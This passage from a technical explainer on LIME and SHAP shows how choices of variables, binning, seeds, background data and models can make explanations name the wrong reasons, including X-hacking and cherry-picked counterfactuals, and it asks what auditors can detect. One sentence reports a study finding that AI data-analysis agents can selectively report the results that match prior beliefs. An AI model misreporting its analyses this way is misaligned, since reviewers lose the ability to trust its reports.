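A surrogate can assign coefficients only to variables the analyst chooses. The analyst can change the form of an existing variable by binning it, but can also leave out one of the model's inputs or add a quantity that the model never receives.

LIME's explanations may name variables other than the model's own inputs, so that people can understand them. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and an image classifier may work on three colour values per pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to report words and image segments instead. They add that the right variables depend on the reader. A machine-learning specialist may be able to follow a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic links between variables), while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features.

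The same freedom lets the analyst decide what can count as a reason. Suppose the bank's analyst leaves the debt ratio off the list for the refused applicant. Time in the job keeps its coefficient of 0.18 and becomes the main reason for the refusal, and neither more samples nor a different kernel width will restore the debt ratio to the explanation. The omission shows in R² on LIME's samples, which falls from 0.98 to about 0.29. But a fidelity score based on real customers may not fall at all if another variable on the list carries the same information.

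### A perfect imitation that names the wrong variable

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved with two variables that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still mislead. The variable x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model returns 1 if x₂ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. An explanation that applies the same rule to x₁ matches the model on every case in the data, although the model never uses x₁. If x₂ is something a lender must not consider and x₁ is harmless, the explanation makes an unacceptable model look acceptable.

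Fidelity here means the share of real cases on which the explanation and the model give the same answer. (LIME's R² is different because LIME calculates it on its own perturbed samples.) An explanation can have high fidelity even if the variables it names are not the ones the model uses.

The argument weakens as the correlation falls. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the two rules agree in a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of cases.

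| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Cases on which the rules agree |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% |
| 0.90 | 85.6% |
| 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.9, which most analysts would call very high, the explanation disagrees with the model on one case in seven. But a real dataset may contain many partial stand-ins for x₂. If ten variables each have a correlation of 0.9 with x₂, and their errors are independent, a rule based on their average agrees with the model on 95% of cases.

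Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general result. For example, if the best explanation disagrees with the original model on 1% of cases, and a second model built without the forbidden variables disagrees with the original on 2%, then some explanation without those variables disagrees with the original on at most 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% of cases. This assumes that simple rules can describe the second model as well without the forbidden variables as with them, which is plausible because that model does not use them.

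High agreement is also easy to reach when one answer is rare. If a model approves 95% of applicants, the explanation "the model approves everyone" has a fidelity of 95% and names no variables.

### Samples that break the correlation

The two rules agree only because x₁ and x₂ vary together in the data. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model returns 0, whereas the explanation predicts 1. LIME samples each column separately, which creates many such cases, so the two rules agree on only half of its samples.

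Suppose LIME may use both variables, and the case being explained is in the top quarter of each. The model returns 1 for every sample in the top quarter of x₂ and for a third of the samples outside it, so x₂ gets a coefficient of about 0.67. The coefficient of x₁ approaches zero, as Garreau and von Luxburg proved for columns the model does not use. If the analyst allows only x₁, its coefficient still approaches zero, and so does R².

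LIME's unrealistic samples can distort an explanation, but here they make the substitution detectable. A sampling method that preserved the correlation between x₁ and x₂ would remove this evidence. If the two were equal in every sample, any division of the 0.67 between them would fit equally well, and LIME's ridge penalty would give each about 0.33. If only x₁ were on the list, it would get the full 0.67, and R² would be the same as if only x₂ were listed.

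An auditor who scores explanations only on past customers would therefore miss the substitution. Changing x₁ and x₂ separately would reveal it, but this is not always possible. If a model receives a street address and the explanation names "average income in the neighbourhood", there is no income column to change. The analyst has to choose which other addresses to try, and the result depends on that choice.

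### Forty-one law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested how people respond to such explanations. They used US state court records from 1990 to 2009, covering about 32,000 defendants on bail and 37 features. The task was to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit a new crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a model should use for bail decisions and which it should ignore. The students most often wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students wanted. The model was a set of if-then rules with 83% accuracy.

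Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Previous jail and failure to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
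| The model's own rules | named | not named | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | not named | not named | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | named | named | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | not named | named | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations described the same model, and their fidelities differed by less than two percentage points. Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and the students gave written reasons consistent with this. Explanation 2 had the highest fidelity and produced the least trust, which was appropriate because nearly everyone rejected the model after seeing its rules.

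Each group had about ten people, so one different answer would change a percentage by about ten points. The main contrast is still too large to attribute to chance: about 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with about 16 of the other 20. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that naming the two desired features raised trust further, but the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people, which is too few to establish that.

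The study also used only one dataset, and its explanations were rule lists covering the whole model. A local surrogate shows a few coefficients for one person, and readers may respond to it differently. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured fidelity on real defendants, so correlated features could stand in for race and gender. Samples that changed each feature separately would probably have lowered the scores of explanations 1 and 3.

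In a small follow-up, the remaining six students could explore several explanations of the same model and ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, which is close to the 9.1% among students who saw its rules. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that exploring explanations prevents the mistake, and exploring helps only readers who know which question to ask.

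### When the model itself uses a stand-in

Two of the bail explanations left out variables that the model used. A model can also rely on a feature correlated with gender instead of gender itself. An accurate explanation will then name that feature and not gender.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied this with 350 people who judged loan applications with a model's help. They took real records from a lending website and assigned each applicant an artificial gender so that women repaid late more often. Some participants worked with a model that received the applicant's gender. Others worked with a model that, instead of gender, received the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Both models predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women that participants saw. The explanations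 were accurate because they showed the actual weights of a logistic regression.

People who saw explanations were better at noticing the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both versions, they accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's decisions instead of questioning them.

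Halfway through the experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model was biased. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges were associated with women. Without explanations, knowing both facts made participants more likely to call the model unfair but did not make their decisions fairer. Participants who knew both facts and also saw explanations accepted more women. Readers may therefore need to know what a model's variables stand for, as well as which variables it uses.

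### Splitting and grouping

A variable's rank can also depend on how many entries it has on the list. Patel ranked whole columns because one-hot encoding would have given occupation 15 separate attributions.

Suppose a model has no interactions, and KernelSHAP gives age an attribution of 0.10. The model adds 0.09 to the risk of people who work in retail and subtracts 0.06 for people in any of 14 other occupations. All 15 occupations are equally common in the background data. For a retail worker, the attributions are:

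| Variable | Occupation as one variable | Occupation as 15 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.14 | – |
| Works in retail | – | 0.084 |
| Does not work in one of the other 14 occupations | – | 0.004 each |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The 15 columns still add up to 0.14, but age is now listed first. A reader who wants only the main reason would see "occupation" in one version and "age" in the other, although the model and the total are the same.

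Grouping has the opposite effect. If debt ratio, income and savings have attributions of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, each ranks below age. Grouped as "finances", their combined attribution is 0.15, which ranks above age. An analyst could therefore play down age by grouping the financial variables, or emphasise it by listing them separately.

Grouping variables is sometimes justified. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes treating strongly correlated predictors as a single predictor when a lender explains a refusal. Changing one such predictor without the other can produce combinations unlike anything in the data, where the model is unreliable. But grouping hides which of the variables the model uses. Combining x₁ and x₂ from the earlier example would correctly attribute the whole effect to the pair, but would not show that the model relies only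 on x₂.

Because separate attributions may not add up correctly when a model has interactions, *groupShapley* (2021) adds or removes all the columns of a group together, as if they were one feature. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) instead recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It divides the total among the groups and then divides each group's share among its columns, so the columns' shares add up to the group's. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* proves that treating the encoded columns of a categorical variable as one group gives the same attribution as the original variable. The analyst still has to decide which variables belong together, which is obvious for fifteen columns that encode occupation but a matter of judgement for a group such as "finances".

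### Three meanings of an important variable

A statement such as "debt ratio is important" can mean three things. It can mean that the model uses the debt ratio, so changing this input alone changes the output. It can mean that the debt ratio predicts the model's output, so knowing it helps someone guess the decision. Or it can mean that the debt ratio causes the real outcome, so reducing someone's debt would make them less likely to default.

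Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several such meanings by when a variable would count as irrelevant, and use small examples to show that a variable can be irrelevant under one definition but not another. In one example, an outcome is the average of two identical variables. The formula uses both, but neither adds information once the other is known. In another, X causes M and M causes the outcome, so X is a cause but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses M. For a lender, X could be losing a job, M missed payments and the outcome default.

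| Variable | Does the model use it? | Does it predict the model's output? | Does it cause the real outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in the two-variable proof | no | yes | not specified |
| Gender, when Goyal and colleagues' model received only the university | no | yes | no, because they assigned it afterwards |
| Job loss, when a model uses only missed payments | no | yes, for someone who does not know about the missed payments | yes |
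| Asthma in a model of pneumonia deaths | yes | yes | not in the direction the model suggests |

The asthma case, which Garreau and von Luxburg recount, comes from work by Caruana and colleagues. A model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients sooner. A LIME explanation showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk would describe the model accurately. It would help a hospital decide not to deploy the model, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthma protects patients might delay treating those who have it.

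Whether a model uses a variable depends on the range of inputs considered. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between a model that ignores a variable everywhere and one that ignores it only near a particular input. The bank's model uses the debt ratio, but changing the applicant's ratio from 41% to 42% has no effect because both are above the 35% threshold.

Shapley methods can measure either how much the model uses a feature or how much the feature helps predict the model's output, depending on how they fill in missing features. Suppose a model returns x₂, and x₁ and x₂ each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. For a person whose values are both 1, KernelSHAP gives x₂ an attribution of 1 and x₁ an attribution of 0, because it draws missing values from the background data regardless of the known ones. Another version estimates the missing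 values from the known ones. If only x₁ is known, its estimate of x₂ is 0.9, so x₁ gets 0.45 and x₂ gets 0.55, even though the model never uses x₁.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that ignoring the correlation is the right way to drop a feature, because the question is what happens to the output when someone changes an input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which was not an input, got credit only when they followed the correlations, and the other features then got less. They note that following the correlations could help reveal a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive variable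 that its developers had excluded, although a simple correlation analysis could do so too.

Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on two tasks. For a loan model, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time, and recorded the change in predicted risk. The risk fell much more when the features were ranked by the version that ignores correlations. This supports using that version to explain a refusal, but the test favours it, because both the test and the method change inputs without adjusting the correlated ones. A real applicant may be unable to change their income without also changing their debt ratio.

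The other task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. When applied to a lasso model fitted to these data, the version that follows correlations found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Those genes may matter to a biologist choosing which genes to test, even though the model does not use them.

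## Choosing one explanation from many defensible ones

Each choice described so far can change an explanation by itself, and an analyst has to make all of them every time. Suppose the bank's analyst considers ten random seeds, five kernel widths, four ways of binning, three list lengths and two explainers, LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP has no adjustable kernel width, so the analyst considers five sets of background data for it instead. The applicant sees only one of the resulting 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 explanations of the refusal.

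Many of the 1,200 explanations would be nearly identical, because a new seed hardly changes this applicant's coefficients. Other choices, such as the binning, change the main reason. With widths of at least 1 and lists of one, two or three features, only the last of the four binnings in the earlier table, which splits just the debt ratio at the median, puts time in the job first. It does so at every such width and list length, so about 150 of the 600 LIME explanations would give time in the job as the main reason.

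KernelSHAP's background data can have the same effect. If the background is a single borrower with high debt and a long-held job, the baseline risk is 0.45, and KernelSHAP attributes the entire difference of 0.25 to time in the job. It attributes nothing to the debt ratio, because both people's ratios are above 35%. An analyst could defend this background as a comparison with similar borrowers.

Choices can also be combined. If the top debt bin held 39% of customers, both LIME coefficients would be about 0.18, and which feature ranked first would depend on the seed. When two features have close coefficients, trying several seeds makes it easy to find a particular order. With the earlier coefficients of 0.21 and 0.20, the weaker feature has about a 99% chance of ranking first at least once in ten runs.

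### Selection without intent

This can happen even if the analyst doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose the analyst expects time in the job to be the main reason, tries one of the 600 LIME explanations at random, and changes the settings if the result looks wrong. The first try has a 25% chance of matching the expectation, and the chance of getting a match within five tries is 76%. The analyst may sincerely believe the earlier attempts were badly configured, but the bank would still be reporting the analyst's expectation as a finding.

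Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how people make this choice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations of a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. When a pair disagreed, participants said which explanation they would rely on, if either, and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better.

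Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, five gave no way of deciding, and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but a more recent survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) found similar habits. Among its respondents, 27.9% had found it unclear how to choose a method's parameters, and 46.5% had compared explanations with expert knowledge.

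It is sensible to compare an explanation with expert knowledge, but risky to keep changing the settings until the two agree. If a model relies on something it should not, an accurate explanation will look wrong to an expert, and the analyst may discard the result that would have revealed the fault.

Automation makes such searches easier. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examines AI agents that analyse data and argues that prior beliefs can influence which defensible analyses an agent explores and which result it reports. Many of the selectively chosen reports passed a methodological review, so reviewers who see only the final report can miss the search behind it.

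### Changing the explainer and changing the model

Two explanations can differ because an analyst changed the explainer or the model. If the model changed, both explanations may be correct, each for its own model.

Krishna and colleagues measured the first kind of disagreement by applying six methods to the same models. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so seed noise should account for little of the disagreement. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods used the same hand-drawn segments, probably only a few per picture, which makes agreement easier. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. That comparison included four gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals, so it overstates the choice available to someone who has only LIME and KernelSHAP.

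Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, distinguished three cases: repeated runs of one method on one model, one method on different models, and different methods on one model. They trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 networks on news articles, varying only the random starting weights within each dataset. They then compared only the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

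The number of samples needed for an explanation to be stable across repeated runs varied between networks. The largest difference was a factor of twelve, but it came from a gradient method. On the news data, LIME settled at 50 samples for one network and needed 300 for another. The software's defaults, 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, were too few for many networks. On breast cancer data with 30 features, 25 samples were too few to determine KernelSHAP's coefficients, and repeated explanations differed by tens of thousands.

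They then used larger samples and compared explanations from different networks. Networks with almost indistinguishable outputs often had very different lists of top features. Different methods also gave different explanations of the same network, and the pair of methods that differed most was not the same for every dataset. A setting or explanation that suits one network may therefore not suit another, even if the two are similarly accurate.

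Which source of disagreement matters more depends on the data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared retraining the model with drawing new background rows. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows. Drawing new background rows caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows, perhaps because models trained on more data resemble one another more closely. The explainer used only 100 background rows, and using more might have reduced their share of the disagreement.

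### X-hacking

In *X-Hacking* (2025, first posted in 2024), Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues define X-hacking as deliberately searching among models for one that gives a desired explanation and is still acceptably accurate. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report those that give a statistically significant result. The explainer can work correctly throughout, because the analyst selects the model it explains.

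X-hacking is possible because many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. Sharma and colleagues call a model defensible if it predicts at least as well as a baseline, here a random forest with default settings. An analyst can then present the chosen model as the result of ordinary modelling decisions that would each pass peer review.

They tested this on 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each one, they took the feature with the largest average SHAP value in the baseline forest and checked whether it remained in the top three in more accurate models. For about a third of the datasets, the feature stayed in the top three in every more accurate model they found. For a similar share, it dropped out of the top three in almost all of them. In data on heart disease, some more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

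In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the importance of each dataset's top four features, 92 in all. They found no defensible model for 20 of these. They take this as a sign that those features resist X-hacking, but it could also mean that the baseline's accuracy was hard to beat.

Simulations helped explain the differences between datasets. When two features carried nearly the same information, a model could switch from relying on one to relying on the other, which changed the SHAP values without reducing accuracy. Switching became harder as the features shared less information. Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all features were independent, nobody could manipulate the attributions this way without changing the accuracy.

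These experiments show what an analyst could do, but Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done it. Most of their results concern importance averaged over 100 rows, so they do not show how easily someone could change the explanation for one loan applicant. Changing the model might also change that applicant's estimated risk, which is 0.70 in all 1,200 explanations above.

### A gene list that follows the tuning grid

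Analysts can also choose among models as a side effect of routine tuning. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, studied logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The models had a penalty on large coefficients, similar to the one in LIME's surrogate. The strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter, which analysts set before training. They usually try a range of values, called a grid.

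Bensmail fitted 10,000 models, one at each of 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients. Average accuracy was 98.4%. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but different genes ranked highly in their explanations. The gene *HMGCS2* was among the top 50 in strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, but never in weakly penalised ones. *CCK* was in the top 50 in 2 splits under strong penalties and 87 under weak ones.

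Bensmail then simulated a common way of reporting such results. Each simulated researcher took ten splits and ten penalty strengths, averaged the explanations of the resulting 100 models, and reported the top 50 genes. On average, 41 of those 50 genes were also in the top 50 of a single fitted model. The centre of the grid largely determined which model that was, with a rank correlation of 0.92 over 350 simulated researchers.

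Averaging was not neutral, because the weight each kind of model received depended on the grid. For 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the averaged list also combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any of the models that went into it, so it did not explain any model whose accuracy had been measured.

The choice of grid could affect later research. Bensmail compared two grids, one centred on strong penalties and one on weak ones, using the same patients and splits. The models' average accuracies differed by 0.06 percentage points. If two researchers each used a different grid and picked ten genes for further study, their lists would share 6.8 genes on average. Bensmail then removed 25 genes that both kinds of model reliably reported, reasoning that a researcher would treat them as known biology. Without those genes, the lists shared only 2.4.

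The study gives good evidence that most of this variation came from the models. SHAP returns the same explanation every time for these regressions, yet its explanations depended on the grid in the same way. LIME also added noise. Two strongly penalised models shared 93% of their top 50 genes under SHAP but 78% under LIME.

Bensmail also rebuilt a published study that predicted tumours' resistance to radiation, and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the 915 samples. Two lists of 50 genes shared about 47 when they came from explaining one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, but about ten when they came from explaining two models on the same 40 patients.

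The results do not show which genes matter biologically, or how often real researchers would report such different lists. Correlation between genes may explain why the lists differ, but Bensmail could not establish this. Bensmail declares UK patent applications covering the analysis framework as a competing interest.

### What an outsider can detect

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, ask whether an auditor could tell that someone had selected an explanation. They study counterfactual explanations rather than local surrogates. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision.

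Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's real criterion ranks another available explanation above it. In their example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have received the loan if she had earned up to €10,000 more and worked two more years. Another valid explanation is that she would have received it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, and by that rule the second explanation should have come first because it changes only her sex.

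An auditor sees only the criterion the provider states. The provider can look at all the explanations, pick one, and then state a reasonable criterion that ranks it first. In another example, switching the criterion from the number of changes to the total distance was enough to justify an explanation that avoided gender.

Hinns and colleagues tested an audit with full access, using a random forest trained on census data. The provider stated a criterion for choosing explanations and shared the code and seeds, but secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated criterion was distance, the auditor found the discrepancy in the first ten cases. When it was the number of changes, many explanations tied, and the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases but eight discrepancies in 100. At that rate, an auditor checking ten randomly chosen cases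 would miss the problem 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

An auditor with partial access may lack the seeds or the model, and ordinary variation between runs can then hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues used matching seeds to compare runs that avoided the sensitive features with unrestricted runs. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average, so they looked better on a standard measure of quality.

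Manipulation is nearly impossible to detect from the explanations alone. If any model and any method could have produced them, every explanation is consistent with the provider's account. One exception is when the provider makes a claim about the model that the explanations contradict. For example, a provider may describe a model as linear while its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men.

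The same levels of access apply to a local surrogate, but LIME has no agreed criterion for the best explanation, so a provider has even more freedom to justify a choice afterwards.

| Access | What an auditor of a surrogate could check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model, code, settings and seed | whether the stated run gives the reported numbers, and how other settings change them | runs and settings that the analyst tried and dropped |
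| Model outputs only | whether plausible settings give a similar explanation | whether a difference comes from selection or from unknown settings |
| Explanation only | contradictions, such as KernelSHAP attributions that do not add up to the reported difference in prediction | almost everything else |

Sharing code does not solve the problem because the code shows how to produce the reported explanation, not what else the analyst tried. If an analyst tries ten seeds and publishes the code with only the seventh, readers can reproduce that explanation exactly but cannot tell that there were nine others. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the choice beforehand, for instance by declaring a set of seeds and combining their results.

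### What limits the choice

Requiring a minimum fidelity would rule out many of the bank's 1,200 explanations. The table shows LIME's R² for the four binnings at the default width.

| Bins | First reason | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles for both | debt ratio | 0.98 |
| Deciles for both | debt ratio | 0.37 |
| Split at the median for both | debt ratio | 0.30 |
| Debt ratio split at the median, time in the job in quartiles | time in the job | 0.50 |

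Requiring an R² of at least 0.9 would leave only the quartiles, which would remove every LIME explanation that ranks time in the job first. The requirement works unusually well here because the model's thresholds lie exactly on the quartile edges. In Patel's study of a real random forest, the median R² was about 0.54, so the same requirement would have rejected at least half of the explanations. Fidelity measured on real cases can also be high when an explanation omits variables. In the bail study, explanations that left out race and gender scored above 97%.

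Features with a large lead are harder to displace. If two coefficients are 0.30 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.02, the chance that at least one of ten seeds reverses their order is about 0.2%. In Patel's tests, the top three features stayed the same for at least half of the people under every binning. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that one type of neural network kept the same leading feature in 96% to 97% of runs on the two small datasets, but in only 70% on a large credit dataset. New bins or background data can still displace a feature whose lead is large relative to seed noise, because they can shrink the lead.

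The bank also has less freedom to choose an explanation when others can inspect its model. An outsider who can query the model could rerun LIME with many settings and find that the debt ratio usually ranks first. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar check for X-hacking, in which a reviewer trains a range of plausible models and sees whether the reported explanation is extreme compared with theirs. However, researchers have also built biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

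*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI to rerun published empirical studies with other defensible choices, an approach related to multiverse analysis. In one study, the published way of constructing the sample was the only one of several tested that gave a statistically significant result. Such a pattern is a reason to ask questions, but according to the paper it does not establish selective reporting or intent, because researchers can have many reasons for choosing one specification over another.

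## Versions of the method designed to be more stable

Researchers have changed almost every step of LIME to make repeated explanations agree. Some versions draw more samples, or draw them more efficiently, which reduces the noise in the coefficients without changing the values they converge to. Others change the neighbourhood or the regression, so their coefficients would differ from LIME's even with unlimited samples. Repeated runs of these versions may agree closely even though the explanation has become less accurate.

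### Drawing enough samples, or better ones

S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, decides how many samples LIME needs to select its features. At each step of the lasso path, it compares the two leading candidates' correlations with the residual, ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and accepts the first candidate if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z · s · √(2/n)

Here n is the number of samples, s measures how much the difference varies from one sample to the next, and z is 1.645 at the 5% level. The 2 allows for noise in both runs, because the aim is for two runs to choose the same feature. If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples would settle the choice, draws them and starts again.

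This can take many samples. In the earlier example, two features had coefficients of 0.21 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.02 at 5,000 samples. With that many samples, the same test would require a gap of 0.066, but the actual gap is 0.01, so S-LIME would need about 216,000 samples. If the two coefficients were exactly equal, no number of samples would be enough, so the user sets a cap. When S-LIME reaches the cap, it makes one last selection without the test.

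On the breast cancer data, with a cap of 10,000 samples, the average Jaccard index for lists of four features rose from LIME's 0.81 to 0.96, but for lists of five it rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. For one case with the support-vector machine and a cap of 100,000, the index for lists of five rose from 0.18 to 0.67. LIME used only 1,000 samples in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the test and how much from the extra samples.

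GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, makes better use of each sample than LIME. LIME makes altered copies of an image by keeping or removing each superpixel with equal probability, then gives a low weight to copies that lack many superpixels. With the kernel Tan and colleagues used, each missing superpixel multiplies the weight by e^(−1/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. GLIME accounts for this factor when sampling, by keeping each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), and weights all copies equally. With unlimited samples, both methods give the same coefficients.

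Suppose a picture has 20 superpixels and the kernel width is 1. A typical LIME copy lacks ten superpixels and has a weight of about 0.00005. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 5,000 such copies are equivalent to about 100 equally weighted ones. Their total weight is about 2.5, so a ridge penalty of 1 shrinks the coefficients considerably. GLIME removes five or six superpixels from a typical copy, and its 5,000 copies have a total weight of 5,000. It converges faster because it wastes few samples and the penalty has little effect.

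Tan and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. With d superpixels, LIME's bound includes a factor of 2^(8d), while GLIME's grows only as d⁵. Fewer samples may be enough for either method, so the bounds alone do not prove that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME.

In the photograph experiments described earlier, at a width of 0.25, GLIME was stable with 200 to 400 samples, whereas LIME was still unstable after 2,000. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula, because at that width GLIME would remove a given superpixel only once in about nine million draws. For a picture with 20 superpixels, all 400 samples would almost certainly be identical to the original. Every superpixel would then get the same coefficient, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would list the same ones every time. However, Tan and colleagues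 report that GLIME also had a higher R² than LIME, which suggests that their samples did vary. GLIME also needed fewer samples than LIME at larger widths, where this problem does not arise.

GLIME needs no extra calls to the black-box model, but the user still has to choose the width. Another version adds random noise to the image instead of removing superpixels, so it needs no fill colour. The user has to choose the type of noise, however, and Tan and colleagues found that different types fitted best at different distances from the image.

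*Green LIME* aims to reduce the number of calls to the model. It uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements that make estimates as precise as possible. For a straight-line surrogate in one feature, it selects two points at equal distances on either side of the explained value. A deterministic model returns the same output for repeated calls at the same point, so Green LIME scatters the remaining samples closely around the two points.

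The test of Green LIME used a one-feature polynomial and only ten samples per explanation. Over 100 runs, Green LIME had a lower average error than LIME at 10 of 11 points. At the eleventh, on the edge of the data, its error was about 35% higher. The kernel widths came from OptiLIME's method, which runs LIME many times, so Green LIME reduces the number of model calls only if a good width is already known. Green LIME also has no procedure for selecting features.

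Placing the samples well does not determine how local the explanation should be. For the earlier curve x³ − 3x, the line through the two points at a distance a on either side of zero has a slope of a² − 3. The slope is −2 at a distance of 1 and +1 at a distance of 2, and repeated runs would agree closely at either distance.

### Replacing the random neighbourhood

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, replaces random samples with training data, whose rows describe real people. It groups these rows by hierarchical clustering, which merges similar rows into larger and larger groups. It then finds the cluster containing the training row nearest to the input being explained, and fits a linear regression to the black-box model's outputs for the rows in that cluster. Every run uses the same rows, so the coefficients are the same each time.

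The analyst needs access to the training data, which may contain few rows near the explained input. Zhou and colleagues point out that dataset size affects cluster quality, and Tan and colleagues warn that the surrogate may be a poor local approximation. Changing the number of clusters can also change which rows enter the regression.

Because DLIME uses real rows, it also keeps the correlations that LIME's sampling removes. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, as in the earlier two-variable proof, DLIME cannot be used to determine which one the model uses.

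*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) builds the neighbourhood around the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It adds a little random noise to the input to create nearby points. It then moves each point across the boundary with an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that reverses the prediction. A second attack crosses back, leaving a pair of points close together on opposite sides. Finally, it fits a logistic regression to all the pairs.

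Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets, with three types of neural network for each. It had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations and the best stability in 12. They tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, so if they counted the best version each time, ABLE had more chances to rank first than the other methods. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, which an outsider cannot obtain from a service that returns only predictions.

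ABLE explains what would reverse a decision, which can differ from what contributed most to the score. The refused loan applicant could get below the bank's 0.5 limit by reducing the debt ratio from 41% to 35% or by staying in the job for another four months. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 percentage points for the debt ratio and 40 months for time in the job. In standard deviations, the boundary for time in the job is nearer (0.1 against 0.6), so ABLE's pairs would mostly lie on either side of it and time in the job would be the main reason. If the analyst instead entered debt as a fraction and time in the job in months, the distances would be 0.06 and 4, and debt would be the main reason.

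### Text variants from a language model

LIME deletes words from a text, which can leave ungrammatical fragments unlike any text in the classifier's training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to replace words instead. For each sample, the method marks some words to keep and others to replace, and the language model writes a fluent text that leaves the kept words unchanged. Half of the 20 samples use neutral replacements meant to preserve the predicted class, and the other half use replacements meant to change it.

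Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They compared the explanations with words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.68 on film reviews and 0.60 on ungrammatical sentences. The reported gains over LIME imply that LIME scored about 0.51 and 0.25.

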